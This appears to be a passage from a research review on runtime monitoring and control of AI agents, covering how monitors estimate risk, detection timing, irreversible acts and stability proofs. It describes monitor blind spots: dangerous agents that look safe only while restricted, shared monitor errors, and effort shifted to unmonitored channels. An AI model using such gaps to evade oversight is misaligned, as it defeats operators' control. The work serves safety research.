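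Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A dangerous model shows a warning sign on 20 per cent of steps when it can execute code and never when it cannot, while a safe model never shows one. The monitor disables code execution and sees ten steps without a warning sign. If it ignores its own restriction, it calculates the probability that the model is dangerous as

0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 10%

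The correct answer is still 50 per cent, because both kinds of model behave identically without code execution. A monitor that made this mistake would restore code execution, detect warning signs, disable code execution again and repeat the cycle, much like the hospital that retrained its alert on treated patients.

CENTRY's guarantee rules out this mistake only by assuming that the estimated probabilities are calibrated for the policy in use. To satisfy this assumption, an operator needs evidence of how the system behaves under each restriction, including those the monitor rarely uses. CENTRY also keeps adapting its policy to new evidence, so probabilities calibrated for an earlier policy may not be calibrated for the current one.

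Deciding which restriction to lift is harder still. Banerjee and Raju divide the total risk between the system's data, hardware and model, but they note that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each contributes. If harmful behaviour falls after the monitor cuts the computing budget and disables code execution at the same time, the records do not show which restriction worked. Changing one restriction at a time would help, but it would slow the response.

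This kind of estimate is most useful in a long deployment where the risk rises and falls and the operator can test restrictions separately. The operator could then use it to lift a restriction that RiskGate would keep indefinitely. It is a poor basis for loosening limits on an agent that behaves well only while restricted, because evidence of this appears only after the restriction is lifted.

### Detecting a violation in time

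Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat runtime monitoring as a control problem under partial observation. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. In their model, several monitors take noisy readings of an agent's risk at regular intervals. The agent can switch, unobserved, into a mode where its risk drifts towards the edge of the safe set. Once the readings provide enough evidence of the switch, a controller cancels the drift.

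For this to work, the drift must not reach the edge first:

expected detection time + reaction time < time to leave the safe set

The time to leave is the distance to the edge divided by the speed of the drift. The expected detection time is

Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α) / I)

where Δ is the interval between readings, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and I measures how much evidence one reading provides.

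In the paper's example, a trading agent is 2 units from its borrowing limit and drifts towards it at 0.1 units per second, so it leaves the safe set after 20 seconds. With α = 0.001, I = 0.2 and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, the outcome depends on the interval between readings.

| Interval between readings | Detection plus reaction | Compared with 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.6 seconds | well within the limit |
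| 0.5 seconds | 17.6 seconds | just within the limit |
| 30 seconds | 17.5 minutes | far too slow |

Meeting the condition is not enough, because the agent's risk also fluctuates at random. If detection and reaction took exactly 20 seconds, more than half of the violations would leave the safe set. Reducing false alarms also slows detection. With readings every 0.1 seconds, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the detection time to about 7 seconds.

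Adding monitors helps less if they share a source of error, such as the same activity log. When half of the error variance is common to all the monitors, averaging ten of them reduces the variance by only 45 per cent, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than 50 per cent.

Nagaraj and Lee also recognise that when a controller holds down an agent's risk, the agent looks compliant, which hides the evidence the controller needs. They therefore have the monitors read the agent's attempted actions before any are blocked, and assume that interventions do not affect these attempts. The guardrail tests by Sankar and colleagues contradict this assumption, since explaining denials reduced the number of blocked calls.

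All the numbers in the model are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee tested their formulas only on simulations of the same equations. The condition is a useful minimum requirement for any monitor that waits for evidence before it acts. Operators need an estimate of how quickly an agent could leave the safe set in order to choose how often to check it.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Some harmful acts leave no time to react. An agent that sends a payment or deletes a database does the damage in a single step. Nagaraj and Lee represent such acts as random events that occur at a constant rate Λ, so the probability of at least one in a period of length T is

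1 − e^(−ΛT)

With a rate of 0.001 per hour, the probability over 100 hours is 9.5 per cent. The paper concludes that this figure is the same for every runtime policy, regardless of the monitors' number, speed or powers. Only making the action unavailable to the agent beforehand can lower it, which is why trading firms reject oversized orders at the gateway instead of looking for them afterwards.

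They argue that a monitor learns of the event only when it happens, which is too late. This is correct for an event that gives no warning. Their broader conclusion, that no runtime decision makes any difference, comes from their Assumption 4.12, which states that the event's rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on runtime interventions.

That assumption is hard to reconcile with their own list of interventions, which includes halting the agent and revoking a permission. A halted agent cannot send a payment, and revoking a permission changes which actions are available. A monitor that detects early signs of trouble can therefore change the rate before the event occurs.

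Suppose the monitor intervenes after 20 of the 100 hours. The outcome depends on how the intervention affects the rate in the remaining 80.

| Effect of the intervention on the rate | Probability of the event within 100 hours |
|---|---|
| None, as assumption 4.12 requires | 9.5% |
| Halves it | 5.8% |
| Reduces it to zero | 2.0% |
| Triples it | 22.9% |

If interventions lower the rate, the monitor's speed and accuracy matter again, even for irreversible acts. Stopping the agent after 20 hours removes most of the danger, and stopping it sooner would remove more. If interventions raise the rate, the situation is worse than Nagaraj and Lee claim, because a monitor that reduces minor violations can make a catastrophe more likely.

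Both effects can occur at once when an agent has several routes to the same harm. Suppose the blocked route contributes 0.0008 to the hourly rate and all other routes together contribute 0.0002. Blocking it helps as long as the agent's use of the others rises less than fivefold. If the blocked route contributed only half of the total rate, blocking it would do harm if use of the others more than doubled.

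No experiment has measured these rates for AI agents. The coding agents' unsafe requests suggest that obstacles can raise the rate of some dangerous acts, though few of the requested actions would have been irreversible. The agents also made unsafe requests when they had lacked a permission from the start, so removing an action in advance, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend, can have the same side effect.

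A later chapter of their work also points to a rising rate. An attacker divides its effort between a channel the defender can monitor and an unmonitorable one that leads to irreversible harm. Suppose the two channels are equally profitable at first and the harm from each grows with the square root of the effort. If monitoring then cuts the return from the first channel by 63 per cent, the share of effort going into the second rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and the harm done through it rises by a third. The defender chooses this monitoring in advance, so the result does not strictly contradict assumption 4.12, but it does mean that monitoring can affect irreversible harm.

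The practical advice still holds in a narrower form, which is that a control against an irreversible act has to work before the act takes effect. A guardrail that checks every payment before releasing it can do this if it recognises the dangerous ones. For acts that it might miss, Nagaraj and Lee suggest building in a delay between the agent's decision and the moment the act becomes irreversible, such as a settlement period for payments. Their timing condition then applies to the delay. With the trading agent's figures, the delay would have to be well over 3.6 seconds, but if a person with a 12-minute backlog had to review the payment, it would have to exceed 12 minutes.

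Removing an action works best when the agent does not need it. A coding agent, for example, can usually do its work without permission to delete the production database. An agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments, so the safeguard has to be a cap on the amount, a delay or a check before release.

### What a stability proof would need

None of these arguments proves that the combined system of agent and monitor will stabilize. The main obstacle, which Eslami and Yu identified, is that individually harmless mechanisms can be unstable in combination.

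Suppose, for example, that at every step the monitor subtracts 0.8 times the agent's deviation from its intended behaviour. The agent then adapts and becomes more sensitive to the correction, which raises the multiple to 1.2.

| | Correction of 0.8 | Correction of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor uses the current deviation | shrinks by 80% per step | shrinks by 80% per step, changing sign |
| Monitor uses the deviation one step ago | swings shrink by about 11% per step | swings grow by about 10% per step |

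The system tolerates either the delay or the adaptation but not both. Testing each of them separately would have missed the instability.

A proof would therefore need a model of how the agent's behaviour changes under each set of limits, or at least firm bounds on that change. It would also need a measure of distance from the intended condition, and that distance would have to shrink under every set of limits. It would need bounds on how often the limits change, how late the monitor acts and how fast the agent adapts, and it would have to cover all of these together.

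RiskGate comes closest to bounding the number of changes, if the designer restrains the threshold learner. Once the limits stop moving, switching between them can no longer cause instability, but nobody has shown that the agent settles under the final limits. Goujon gives one formula for the dwell time and another for the longest tolerable delay, and notes that a design must satisfy both. As the calculation above shows, satisfying each condition separately may not be enough. CENTRY's policy also adapts over time, so a proof would have to bound how fast it changes too. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the agent's risk returns to normal by itself once a violation ends, which is much of what a stability proof would have to establish.

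None of the four proposals includes a measurement of how an agent's attempts change when its limits tighten or relax. Researchers could measure this by extending Sankar and colleagues' paired runs beyond the first block and changing one limit in some of them.
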